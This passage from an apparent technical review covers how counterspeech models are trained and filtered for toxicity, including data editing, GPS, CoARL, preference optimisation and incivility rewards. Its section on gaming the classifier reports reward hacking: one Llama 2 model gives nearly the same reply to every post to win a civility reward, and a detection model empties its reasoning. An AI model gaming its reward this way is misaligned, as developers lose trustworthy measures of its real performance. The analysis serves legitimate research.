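Fanton and colleagues filtered their training data as they collected it. They trained GPT-2 on the 880 expert pairs and had it write new pairs, both hateful posts and replies. Three reviewers approved good pairs, edited those that were easy to fix, and discarded any whose reply was irrelevant or broke NGO guidelines. They also checked facts and statistics. After the reviewers accepted about 500 pairs, the researchers added them to the data, trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on all of it, and began another round.

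| Round | Discarded | Accepted after editing | Accepted unchanged | Edits per 100 words, whole pair | Edits per 100 words, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 36% | 1.5% | 44 | 53 |
| 2 | 64% | 34% | 1.9% | 41 | 38 |
| 3 | 47% | 47% | 5.7% | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 39% | 50% | 10.9% | 27 | 31 |

At these rates, reviewers had to read about 1,340 pairs in the first round to get 500 usable ones, and about 820 in the fourth. Some of the late improvement came from the hateful posts rather than the replies. Between the third and fourth rounds, edits to the posts fell from 41 to 19 per 100 words, probably because GPT-2 was repeating stock phrases that needed little correction.

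The data became more repetitive. By the fourth round, more than half of the new pairs were about Muslims, and a measure of repeated phrases had doubled. The reviewers reported that the pairs they accepted unchanged were often stereotyped, with replies like "It's unfair to say this about an entire religion". For the last 2,000 pairs, Fanton and colleagues reduced the repetition by varying how they trained and prompted the model, but editing rose again, to between 31 and 37 edits per 100 words.

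Human editors can fix faults that a toxicity classifier would probably miss. GPT-2's reply to a post blaming Jews for the 9/11 attacks was that "Muslims" had committed them. The reply contained no rude words, but it defended one group by blaming another. A reviewer changed "Muslims" to "al Qaeda extremists".

*Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of more than 3,000 fictional multi-turn dialogues, which experts made by editing machine drafts.

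### Does cleaner data make a less toxic model?

No counterspeech study seems to have tested directly whether removing hostile replies from the training data makes a model's output less toxic. Fanton and colleagues measured editing effort and variety, but not toxicity. In *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024), Hengle, Kumar and colleagues dropped humorous replies from their dataset because humour tended to produce vague or offensive text. However, they did not train a second model with those replies included. A proper test would compare a model trained after removing the most hostile replies with a copy trained after removing the same number at random.

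The closest evidence comes from a comparison of training datasets. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on several datasets and had it answer 128 toxic Reddit comments. They scored the replies with Perspective and used a regression to separate the effects of training data from those of other settings. The last column of the table below converts their coefficients into average scores for replies written without extra context.

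| Additional training data | Training pairs rated toxic | Implied average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.06 |
| MultiCONAN | 5.0% | 0.12 |
| Ordinary replies from political forums on Reddit | 19.4% | 0.19 |
| Crowd workers' replies to hateful Reddit posts | 1.5% | 0.28 |

The dataset with the fewest toxic pairs produced the highest average toxicity score, but training on the forum replies, the most toxic of the three collections, multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. Both results can be true because an average can rise without many replies crossing the threshold for "toxic". Many of the crowd workers' replies name a slur or call the post hateful. A model that copied them could get a moderate score on nearly every reply, while a model that copied forum users could produce more openly abusive replies.

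So removing the training replies with the highest scores might do little to lower the average. But these datasets also differ in size, style and subject. The paper gives MultiCONAN's size as 500 pairs instead of 5,003. A model trained on 500 pairs would have had less opportunity to change.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing toxic documents from the pretraining data made a model less likely to generate toxic text but also worse at recognising it. Removing low-quality documents made toxic output more common. A counterspeech model has to recognise hate to oppose it, so it would make sense to filter only the replies and keep the hateful posts.

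Strict thresholds would also remove a lot of good counterspeech. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered web text at Perspective scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The replies that Tekiroğlu and colleagues generated after training on MultiCONAN, including ones that annotators found suitable, averaged between 0.35 and 0.40, above all three thresholds. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies in which detoxifying the training data marginalised dialects and mentions of minority groups. This matters for counterspeech because it usually has to mention those groups.

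### Generate, prune, select

A developer can also leave the training data unchanged, generate many replies, and keep the best. The best-known system of this kind, usually called GPS, comes from *Generate, Prune, Select* (Zhu and Bhat, 2021). Zhu and Bhat designed it to avoid both stock replies ("Please refrain from using such language") and irrelevant ones, such as an objection to a slur for disabled people when the post is about Muslims.

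GPS first builds a large pool of candidates. A small neural network learns to compress each human reply in the training data into a list of numbers and to reconstruct the reply from that list. Given random numbers instead, the network produces new replies. Zhu and Bhat generated 30,000 candidates each for CONAN and the Reddit data and 40,000 for Gab. The network never receives a hateful post, so GPS selects from the same pool for every post in a dataset.

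The pruning step removes ungrammatical candidates, using a classifier trained on 10,657 sentences that linguistics publications had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. It removed 49% of the candidates for CONAN, 40% for Reddit and 37% for Gab. In the paper's illustration, it mistakenly kept a candidate beginning "muslims have the good to the right to build".

The last step chooses a reply for a particular post. A language model converts the post and each candidate into vectors, or lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Because a good reply may not resemble the post it answers, GPS first adjusts each candidate's vector e with a learned transformation:

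e′ = (W + BI)e

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Training tunes W and B so that the adjusted vectors of human replies point in nearly the same direction as those of their posts. GPS then returns the candidate whose adjusted vector is closest in direction to the post's.

Two annotators compared GPS with three other systems on 100 posts from each dataset. They rated GPS's reply the most relevant, or joint most relevant, for 83% of CONAN posts, against 73% for the next best system. On Reddit the figures were 58% and 47%.

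But no step in GPS checks for toxicity, so an insult can get through if it is grammatical and relevant. When Hengle and colleagues compared systems, GPS had an average toxicity score of 0.126, against 0.106 for DialoGPT and 0.108 for QUARC, a system that writes replies in a requested style. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) used different data and included four systems from earlier work that were built or trained for counterspeech. It also found GPS the most toxic of the four, with a score of 0.035, against 0.018 to 0.021 for the other three.

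These gaps are small, but choosing replies for relevance could well contribute to them. GPS replies shared far more distinctive words with the hateful posts than the other systems' replies did, and those words often include slurs and the names of groups. GPS also uses an older, weaker generator, which could explain the gaps just as well.

Zhu and Bhat suggest adding a style classifier to the pruning step, and a toxicity classifier could be added there too. Since the pool is fixed, developers could have people read all 15,400 remaining CONAN candidates before using any of them. This review would not guarantee a good match, because a harmless sentence can still be a bad reply to a particular post.

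Later systems used different generators but kept similar criteria for choosing replies. Song and colleagues used classifiers to pick the most diverse and relevant of several Llama 2 replies. Other researchers choose among replies based on how they expect the conversation to continue after each one.

### The arithmetic of a toxicity filter

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 are toxic. A filter catches 80% of the toxic replies and wrongly rejects 10% of the others.

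| | Toxic | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Kept | 10 | 855 | 865 |

The toxic share falls from 5% to about 1.2%, but 95 of the 135 rejected replies (70%) were acceptable. A less accurate filter removes fewer toxic replies and discards more acceptable ones. Gligorić and colleagues found that Perspective wrongly flagged 20% of counterspeech and missed 37% of hateful posts. At those error rates, about 19 toxic replies would remain among 779 (2.4%), and the filter would discard 190 acceptable ones. The miss rate for toxic replies could differ, though, because the 37% was measured on hateful posts.

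The 95 lost replies will be concentrated among those that mention abuse or name frequently attacked groups, because classifiers often label mentions of abuse as abuse and tend to give higher toxicity scores to text containing those groups' names. If the losses were random, they would hardly matter, since the program could generate about 1,156 drafts to deliver 1,000 replies.

Suppose 200 of the 950 acceptable replies quote the abuse or name the group, and the filter rejects 40% of these but only 2% of the other 750. It still discards 95 replies (80 plus 15), but the specific replies fall from 21% of the acceptable ones to 14% of those that remain. If a post is hard to answer without naming the group, the filter might keep rejecting good drafts until the model produces one bland enough to pass.

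The choice of classifier can make this much worse. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) scored 180 expert replies from CONAN and 180 from MultiCONAN. A classifier trained to detect offensive tweets gave both sets an average of 0.745, while Detoxify gave them 0.076 and 0.062. A filter using the tweet classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would reject nearly all the expert replies. Kronfeld and colleagues think the tweet classifier's scores were probably high because the replies restate hateful or misleading claims.

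Some counterspeech scores high for toxicity even without the text it quotes. Hickey and colleagues found that counterspeech in Reddit's hate forums scored about 88% higher for toxicity than replies that were neither hate speech nor counterspeech. When they removed quoted text, replaced common slurs with neutral words, and scored the counterspeech again, the averages barely changed. Much of that counterspeech may have been hostile, though group names, which the check left in place, may also have raised the scores. A filter would therefore make fewer mistakes on a model that imitates angry Reddit users than on one that imitates NGO experts.

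The 10 toxic replies that get through are unlikely to be a random sample either. Some will politely agree with the post, so developers could also check each reply together with the post and reject any reply that supports the hate.

### Models that check other models' replies

Several recent systems have one language model criticise text that another has written. Kronfeld and colleagues used this method on replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, some hateful and some only misleading. Eighteen copies of a Claude model, each imitating a real pro-Russian user of X, scored every draft and explained what they liked and disliked. Another copy then rewrote the generator's instructions, and this process ran for up to 25 rounds. The researchers tuned separate generators for persuasiveness, emotional engagement and shareability.

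| Generator's goal | Detoxify score before | Detoxify score after |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 0.130 | 0.060 |
| Emotional engagement | 0.132 | 0.103 |
| Shareability | 0.012 | 0.020 |

The two decreases were statistically significant, but the increase was not. The decreases are not evidence that a critic can detect toxic replies, because none of the critics scored toxicity. Kronfeld and colleagues also added instructions to write naturally and coherently after human evaluators complained about odd phrasing, and that alone could have lowered the scores. The initial scores may also have been unusually high, because the generator for emotional engagement was first instructed to use fearmongering.

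Nath and colleagues use one small model to identify the type of hate and, if a factual claim needs checking, to write a search query. Another small model writes the reply, and no model checks it afterwards. The replies' average Detoxify toxicity score was 0.016, against 0.018 for the best alternatives and 0.020 without the model that analyses the post. These differences are too small to matter much to a reader.

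Work on rewriting toxic text offers a better template. *AMEND* (2026) uses separate critics for toxicity, preserved meaning and fluency, and rejects every candidate if none meets all the requirements. Fluency therefore can't make up for an insult, as it could if the system averaged the scores. *AEGIS* (2026) has a critic check each rewrite against limits on toxicity and change in meaning, for up to three rounds.

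Such a system might remove the insult from a hostile draft and keep the argument, whereas a filter would discard both. But it would also preserve the meaning of a draft that agrees with the hateful post, so using it for counterspeech would require an additional critic that takes the post as input.

### Human review before posting

Like most researchers in this field, Fanton and colleagues want a human moderator to make the final decision, even when a model has written the whole reply. The moderator can judge whether the reply quotes a slur to object to it, whether a statistic is true, and whether the reply fits the conversation.

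Reviewers need training for this work. Fanton and colleagues' reviewers spent two weeks reading NGO guidelines, all 880 expert pairs and 100 edited examples, then practising edits and discussing them with an NGO operator. During the 18-week project they worked no more than two or three hours a day, took regular breaks, and met the researchers every week so that any distress would be noticed.

The reviewers were correcting GPT-2, which wrote the hateful posts as well as the replies, and even in the fourth round they could accept only about one pair in nine without edits. Current models should need far less correction, but reviewers could then easily start approving drafts without reading them closely. After the filter in the example above, they would see a toxic reply only about once in 86 drafts.

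Better drafts also do little to reduce exposure to abuse, one of the main reasons for automating counterspeech. A reviewer still has to read the hateful post to judge whether the reply answers it.

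## Training with rewards and preferred replies

A filter doesn't change the model, so the model keeps writing toxic drafts. Training on hate–reply pairs changes the model, but the loss measures only how well the model predicts the reference reply. Reward training and preference training add a signal that one reply is worse than another. Whether this makes the replies less toxic depends on what the signal measures. CoARL, a 2024 system, includes toxicity in its signal. Other counterspeech systems reward opposition to the post, resemblance to human replies, or a civil conversation afterwards.

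### The three phases of CoARL

Hengle and colleagues built CoARL on the largest version of Flan-T5, which has 11 billion parameters. In the first phase of training, the model learned to explain seven aspects of offensive statements, including the group under attack, the speaker's intent, the implied meaning and the likely emotional effect on the target. Hateful posts are often a single short sentence that leaves the stereotype unstated, and the researchers expected the model to argue against the stereotype better if it could spell it out.

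The second phase was pair training on IntentCONANv2, a dataset of 3,488 hateful posts with about four replies each. One reply is positive, one informative, one questioning and one denouncing. The writers were told not to use threats, name-calling or profanity in the replies. To keep the model from forgetting what it learned in the first phase, Hengle and colleagues froze its existing weights and trained only a small set of added ones.

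In the third phase, the model wrote replies to hateful posts and three classifiers scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the added weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward for a reply is the mean of three scores:

reward = ⅓ [(1 − stance)/2 + quality + (1 − toxicity)]

Stance runs from −1, for a reply that opposes the post, to 1, for one that supports it, so the first term converts it to a scale from 0 to 1 on which opposition is good. Quality estimates how clear and well formed the argument is, also from 0 to 1. The toxicity score comes from Detoxify. (The paper's printed formula divides only the stance term by three, but its text describes a mean.)

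The stance classifier receives the post as well as the reply, which helps keep CoARL from rewarding polite agreement. The reply "I completely agree" would score well for non-toxicity but close to zero for stance.

The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had at the end of the second phase. Without this penalty, the model could learn to produce any strange text that the classifiers happened to score highly.

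### How a mean can favour hostility

When scores are averaged, a good score on one quality can offset a bad score on another. In the table below, the calm reply's scores are roughly CoARL's averages, and the harsher reply's scores are invented.

| Reply | Stance | Quality | Toxicity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | −0.13 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.772 |
| Harsher | −0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.783 |

The calm reply receives a reward of (0.565 + 0.82 + 0.93)/3 = 0.772, and the harsher one receives (0.80 + 0.95 + 0.60)/3 = 0.783. The harsher reply scores slightly higher because its firmer opposition adds 0.078 and its better argument adds 0.043, which together exceed the 0.110 it loses for added toxicity.

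A result in Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, shows how much such a gap could matter. They give the best possible model for any reward combined with a drift penalty of strength β:

new P(reply) ∝ old P(reply) × exp(reward/β)

This resembles the reweighting in steered decoding, except that it applies to whole replies and training builds it into the weights. At CoARL's starting penalty strength of 0.03, the harsher reply's lead of 0.012 would multiply its likelihood relative to the calm one by about 1.5. If the two replies made the same argument equally firmly and differed only in toxicity, the calm one would lead by 0.11, and its relative likelihood would rise by a factor of about 39. So the reward strongly favours the calmer wording of a given argument, but it can still score a rude, forceful argument above a polite, weak one. Real training only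 approximates these ratios, and CoARL adjusts the penalty's strength during training.

Multiplying the three terms instead of averaging them would still score the harsher reply higher, at 0.46 against 0.43 for the calm one. A hard limit, such as giving no reward to any reply with a toxicity score above 0.2, would fix the example, but it would also give no reward to a civil reply that Detoxify scores as toxic because it quotes a slur.

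### What the toxicity reward changed

Hengle and colleagues tested the contribution of each part by removing it and training again. Lower is better for both toxicity and stance.

| Version | Toxicity | Quality | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 without any of this training | 0.321 | 0.710 | −0.113 |
| CoARL without reward training | 0.101 | 0.815 | −0.112 |
| CoARL without the toxicity reward | 0.107 | 0.823 | −0.130 |
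| CoARL without the quality reward | 0.076 | 0.804 | −0.129 |
| CoARL without the stance reward | 0.071 | 0.815 | −0.107 |
| Full CoARL | 0.067 | 0.824 | −0.130 |

Most of the fall in toxicity came before reward training. The first two phases lowered the average score from 0.321 to 0.101, close to the scores of DialoGPT and QUARC in the same comparison. This fits the idea that training on hate–reply pairs moves a model's toxicity towards that of its reference replies, in this case down from a higher starting point. Reward training then lowered the remaining toxicity by a third, to 0.067.

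The toxicity reward accounts for that last third, since the score stayed at 0.107 with only the quality and stance rewards. It also accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the total reward, because quality and stance barely changed.

Hengle and colleagues' discussion of these results doesn't match their figures. They write that dropping the toxicity reward slightly improved argument quality, and suggest that some effective counterspeech may therefore use offensive language. But in their results table, quality is 0.823 without the toxicity reward and 0.824 with it, and stance is identical. They also write that removing the quality reward slightly lowered toxicity, but the toxicity score rose from 0.067 to 0.076. There is no sign in their figures that CoARL's lower toxicity came with weaker arguments, at least as the quality classifier measures them.

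Removing the first phase raised toxicity to 0.124, higher than in the version without any reward training. This may be because a model that has learned to explain a post is less likely to misread it and repeat its claims, which would fit the misreadings that occur in other pair-trained models. But the paper lists no adapter for the version without the first phase, so that version may differ from full CoARL in other ways too.

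The main weakness is that Detoxify supplied both the toxicity reward and the final toxicity scores, so CoARL may partly have learned to avoid slurs and group names. Scoring the replies with a second toxicity classifier would have been a simple check.

Thirty-five evaluators with backgrounds in language technology and social science also ranked replies from CoARL, from the version without reward training, and from ChatGPT with examples in its prompt. They preferred CoARL to the version without reward training 81% of the time for argumentative effectiveness and 72% of the time for relevance to the post. This is good evidence that the third phase helped, but the evaluators didn't compare toxicity, so their rankings can't show that the replies became less toxic.

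The same comparison casts doubt on two of the three reward classifiers. The evaluators judged CoARL more effective than ChatGPT in 62% of cases, but ChatGPT scored higher on argument quality, 0.914 to 0.824. Even less plausibly, ChatGPT without examples averaged 0.118 on stance, which would mean that its replies slightly supported the hateful posts, and untrained Flan-T5 was scored as more opposed to hate than ChatGPT. The stance classifier was trained on ordinary debate topics and may not work when the "topic" is a hateful post.

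### Direct preference optimisation

CoARL needs three extra classifiers and a training loop in which the model keeps writing new replies. Direct preference optimisation needs neither. Its training examples consist of a post and two replies, one marked as preferred. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, takes the place of the drift penalty. Rafailov and colleagues define the loss for one example as

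loss = −log σ(β [log (P(preferred)/P_ref(preferred)) − log (P(rejected)/P_ref(rejected))])

P is the probability the model being trained gives the whole reply, P_ref is the probability the reference model gives it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as P/P_ref for the preferred reply rises relative to P/P_ref for the rejected one. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

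Suppose the reference model, a frozen copy of the model being trained, gives a civil reply a probability of 0.002 and an insulting one 0.004. Real probabilities for whole replies are far smaller, but only the ratios matter. People prefer the civil reply, and β is 0.5. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the civil reply and lower that of the insulting one.

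Suppose the two probabilities have swapped after several such adjustments. The civil reply's ratio is now 2 and the insult's is 0.5. The difference between their logarithms is 1.39, half of that is 0.69, and σ(0.69) is 0.67, so the loss has fallen to 0.41. The push from this example has also weakened by a third, because the algorithm gives each example less weight as the model ranks its two replies more correctly. In early tests by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

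Pair training on the civil reply alone would also have raised its probability, but without directly pushing the insult down.

However, the loss can fall just as far when the model becomes less likely to write the civil reply. Suppose that reply's probability halves to 0.001 while the insult's falls to an eighth of its starting value, 0.0005. The first ratio is still four times the second, so the loss is again 0.41. The lost probability has gone to other texts, which the example gives no information about. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They report that models that lower the probability of rejected replies too far produce overly long text with little variety and lose some of their earlier knowledge.

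### Which replies count as worse

The method teaches a model whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones. To make a model's replies calmer, the two replies in each pair would ideally make the same argument against the post and differ only in tone, but counterspeech researchers have not built their pairs this way.

Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, describe what they believe was the first use of the method for counterspeech. They entered their system in a shared task, a competition on common data, at *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (2025). Entrants generated replies in English, Basque, Italian and Spanish and could use background sentences supplied with each post. The Northeastern team first trained Llama-3 on hate–reply pairs, then applied preference training. The preferred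 reply came from the dataset, and GPT-4o wrote the rejected one, a sentence or two supporting the hateful post.

Training on these pairs teaches a model to oppose the post, but it can't teach much about civility, because none of the rejected replies opposes the post with insults. It may not teach much about opposition either, since a model already trained on hate–reply pairs probably seldom writes open support for hate in GPT-4o's style. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure in which people choose between two replies from the reference model, though they note that developers would often rather reuse public preference data. Rejected replies from the model itself would at least contain faults it actually has.

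The entry's results don't include toxicity, and neither do the measures that the workshop's first paper lists as current. The results table compares the base model before and after preference training on average length and JudgeLM score. JudgeLM uses a language model to compare replies and rank the systems that wrote them.

| Language | JudgeLM before | JudgeLM after | Length before | Length after |
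|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 | 1191.0 | 30.4 | 43.0 |
| Italian | 830.0 | 1004.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 |
| Basque | 1107.5 | 1145.0 | 24.8 | 29.6 |
| Spanish | 894.5 | 873.0 | 35.1 | 43.8 |

The preference-trained model's JudgeLM score fell in Spanish, and a pair-trained chat version of Llama-3 scored higher than it did in Basque, so Wadhwa and colleagues are wrong to write that it did best on every metric. Its replies also grew longer in all four languages, by 19% to 41%, which is one of the symptoms Yang and colleagues describe. Preference training made the chat version worse on the validation data, so the team did not submit that model.

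The published examples suggest that the preference-trained model is more combative. To a post that called Jews less than animals, the pair-trained model answered with a statement about the equal dignity of human beings. The preference-trained model wrote the same sentence, then asked, "Are you saying that you are not aware of it", and ended with a garbled phrase from the background text. Wadhwa and colleagues regard the new reply as more assertive and therefore better. They also present as an improvement a reply that falsely claims that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims". The reply it replaced made the sound point that the violence of a small minority doesn't make all Muslims guilty. A few hand-picked examples can't establish a trend, but nothing in the training would have discouraged combative or false replies.

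Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty (2025), in *Counterspeech the ultimate shield! Multi-Conditioned Counterspeech Generation through Attributed Prefix Learning*, use a related loss that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected replies under the current model and needs no frozen copy of it. Their system, HiPPrO, first learns to write replies with a requested strategy and emotion. It is then trained to prefer the human reply to each post over its own earlier reply. The abstract reports a 38% gain in following the requested strategy and 2% to 3% gains in word overlap with the human replies, but it gives no figure for toxicity.

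This arrangement makes the human replies the standard, and they were often angry. Five annotators labelled the emotion in each of the 13,973 replies, which come from IntentCONANv2, and marked 7,074, just over half, as expressing anger or disgust. A reply can be angry without being toxic, and the writers had instructions to avoid aggressive language. Still, whenever HiPPrO answered a post calmly and the human reply was angry, the training made the calm reply less likely.

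Better pairs may already exist from the making of MultiCONAN, when reviewers edited replies drafted by GPT-2. Developers could use each draft as the rejected reply to a post and the edited version as the preferred one. The edits corrected grammar, facts and relevance as well as hostility, so a model would learn all of these at once unless someone picked out the pairs that differ in tone.

### Scoring the conversation that follows

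CoARL's reward depends on the reply itself. A different approach rewards a reply for the conversation it is likely to start, on the view that a polite reply that provokes a brawl has failed. This requires a way to score conversations, which Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, supply:

S = aU − (1 − a)C

U is the sum, across users, of the square root of the number of uncivil comments each user posts after the reply. C is the same sum for civil comments. Because of the square root, four uncivil comments from one person count less than one each from four people. Yu and colleagues set a to 0.8, so an uncivil comment weighs four times as much as a civil one. They call the highest quarter of scores "high" incivility, the lowest quarter "low" and the rest "medium", which puts the cut-offs at 0.22 and −0.20.

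| What follows the reply | U | C | S | Incivility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Medium |
| One civil comment | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | Low |
| One uncivil and one civil comment | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | High |
| Four uncivil comments from one user | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | High |
| Four uncivil comments from four users | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | High |

The score matches people's judgements well. Two research assistants compared pairs of conversations and agreed on which was more uncivil in 194 cases. The score matched their choice in 94% of these, compared with 89% for the simple percentage of uncivil comments. Its treatment of silence is more debatable. If a reply persuades the original author to stop posting and nobody else joins in, the conversation scores 0, which is worse than if one person had added a polite remark. *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (2024) looks for prosocial behaviour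 in the conversation as well as incivility.

Predicting the score from the hateful comment and the reply is much harder than calculating it afterwards. Yu and colleagues collected 34,115 replies to hateful comments on 39 Reddit forums and trained classifiers to predict high, medium or low incivility. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.52, against 0.32 for always guessing "medium", but scored only about 0.3 on the "low" class. Its F1 rose to 0.75 when it only had to separate the top 5% of replies from the bottom 5%, and to 0.66 for the top and bottom 20%.

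Part of the difficulty is that a conversation depends on more than one reply. In a sample of 200 mistakes, 16% involved a civil reply followed by an uncivil conversation, and 18% involved an uncivil reply followed by a civil conversation. In one case, a user objected to an insult and politely cited a forum rule, but the conversation that followed was highly uncivil.

Replies followed by uncivil conversations contained more angry and hateful words. They were also longer and had more negations, question marks, quotations from the hateful comment, uses of "you" and names of national, religious or political groups, all of which are common in ordinary argument. Yu and colleagues warn that these are correlations, and heated subjects may well attract both longer replies and ruder conversations. A classifier can't separate the features that cause incivility from those that only accompany it, so a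 model rewarded for low predicted incivility may learn to argue less.

### Prompting, choosing and training for civility

Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) used a classifier of this kind to improve replies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*. They tried four methods on hateful comments from Qian and colleagues' Reddit data. The first was to ask for a reply that would lead to low incivility. The second was to generate five or ten candidates and keep the one with the best classifier score. The third was to fine-tune the model, either on existing hate–reply pairs or on real Reddit exchanges that had stayed civil.

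The fourth method was reinforcement learning with PPO, as in CoARL. A reply earned 2 points if the classifier predicted low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high. The reward also included a penalty for drifting from the original model. Hong and colleagues trained other versions to get whoever posted the hateful comment to return to the conversation without hate. Those versions earned 2 points for a predicted return without hate, 1 for no return and 0 for a hateful return.

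The table gives the classifier's predictions as a share of all 2,843 test posts. The "high" column comes from counts in the paper's appendix.

| Method | Predicted low incivility | Predicted high incivility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | 10% |
| Prompt asking for low incivility | 54% | 14% |
| The same prompt, best of ten candidates | 86% | 3% |
| Pair training on CONAN | 23% | 50% |
| Pair training on the Reddit data | 11% | 62% |
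| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 8% |
| Crowd workers' replies | 27% | 44% |

Without any training, a prompt asking for low incivility more than doubled the predicted share of low-incivility outcomes. Choosing among ten candidate replies did better than reinforcement learning. Some of the remaining gap between prompting and reinforcement learning exists because the prompted model returned nothing for 8% of posts, while the trained models always answered.

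The model trained on CONAN pairs and the plain prompt look similar in the first column, but in the second, the classifier predicted high incivility after half of the CONAN-trained model's replies and only a tenth of the plain prompt's. The predictions were worse for the model trained on the Reddit pairs than for the crowd workers whose replies it was trained on. Fine-tuning on real exchanges that had stayed civil helped little, and the classifier predicted low incivility after only about a fifth of the resulting replies.

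Human raters disagreed with these figures, which, taken at face value, suggest that pair training makes a model provocative. Two graduate assistants read 50 replies from each of three methods and judged, yes or no, whether each reply suited the conversation, was relevant, and seemed likely to stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive discussion.

| Method | Predicted low incivility | Suitable | Relevant | Effective |
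|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, best of ten | 86% | 50% | 88% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 74% | 76% | 72% |
| Pair training on CONAN | 23% | 80% | 68% | 80% |

The raters ranked the methods' effectiveness in the opposite order to the classifier. With 50 replies per method, the gap between 72% and 80% is only four replies and means little. The gap between 54% and 80% is harder to dismiss, even though the raters initially agreed on effectiveness only 64% of the time. Much of the disagreement with the classifier seems to come from format. The prompted model often wrote essays, letters or scripts with several speakers, and one of its replies opened with a title and the greeting "Hello fellow Redditors". The classifier was trained on real Reddit comments, so its training data probably contained few such texts, leaving it little basis for judging them.

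Hong and colleagues did not score any of the replies for toxicity. Low predicted incivility is different from low toxicity because it depends on how other people are likely to respond and on the hateful comment itself.

### Gaming the classifier

All the predictions in the first of those two tables come from the classifier that also chose the candidates and supplied the reward, so some improvement is almost inevitable. With the plain prompt, choosing the best of ten raised the share of predicted low incivility from 23% to 69%. But if the classifier labelled drafts "low" at random 23% of the time, at least one of ten drafts would get that label in 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or 93%, of cases. The predicted share would then rise from 23% to 93% without the conversations becoming any more civil.

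The real classifier is weak but still of some use. In tests on real conversations, its weighted F1 was 0.46. When it predicted low incivility, a class that by construction contains about a quarter of all replies, it was right 32% of the time. Replies that earned the full 2 points were therefore only slightly more likely than average to deserve them. Hong and colleagues argue that such classifiers can still reliably identify which of two replies will turn out better, and cite the F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.75 from Yu and colleagues. But those scores come from sorting individual replies at the two extremes, so they don't show how well a classifier compares two ordinary replies to the same post.

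Reinforcement learning can exploit the classifier's errors more thoroughly than choosing among candidates, because it can move the model towards replies the classifier misjudges instead of only picking from what the model already writes. The drift penalty is supposed to limit this, but its starting strength here was 0.1. By the formula from Rafailov and colleagues, one extra point of reward would then favour a reply by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, so the penalty is weak relative to the reward and leaves the model plenty of room to exploit those errors.

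One of Hong and colleagues' models seems to have satisfied the civility reward by giving nearly the same answer to every post. The model was Llama 2, fine-tuned on the Reddit pairs and then trained with the reward. Across the whole test set, it used no words that were absent from the human replies, and its ratio of distinct words to total words rounded to 0.00. Yet the classifier's predicted high incivility fell from 62% after fine-tuning to 2% after reward training, and an automatic measure of text quality rated the model's replies above the human ones, 0.80 to 0.74. Neither measure could detect that the replies no longer responded to the posts.

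The version without prior fine-tuning did not collapse like this, and raters found 76% of its replies relevant, but its published examples are bland. One tells the poster that "It is important to treat everyone with respect and dignity", and contains no question, group name or "you". Another responds to a crude complaint about a video game article by apologising and declining to take part in the discussion. We would expect a reward that penalises features typical of argument to produce bland replies, though Llama 2's chat model often writes this way too.

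Reward hacking also appears in work on detecting hate. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) trains a model to explain its reasoning before it judges whether a meme is hateful. Without a safeguard, the model learned to shorten its reasoning or leave it empty while still collecting a high reward. Adding a penalty for reasoning below a minimum length fixed this. Such a patch works only once someone has noticed the fault, and it is much harder to notice that a counterspeech model has stopped naming Muslims than that an explanation is empty.

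A second classifier offers some protection if it has different weaknesses. In Hong and colleagues' study, 71% of replies from the model trained for civility were predicted to bring the hateful author back without hate, compared with 18% for the plain prompt and 62% for the model trained for that outcome. This suggests that the civility model learned more than the quirks of a single classifier. But both classifiers use the same type of language model and learned from the same collection of Reddit conversations, so they may well share mistakes.

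## Human ratings of the trade-off between safety and argument

Rewarding a model for civility can make its replies bland, which may also make them weak. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024), in *Is Safer Better?*, had people judge replies that the same model wrote with and without an instruction to be safe. The instruction weakened the arguments but made the replies no more polite.

### The guardrails study

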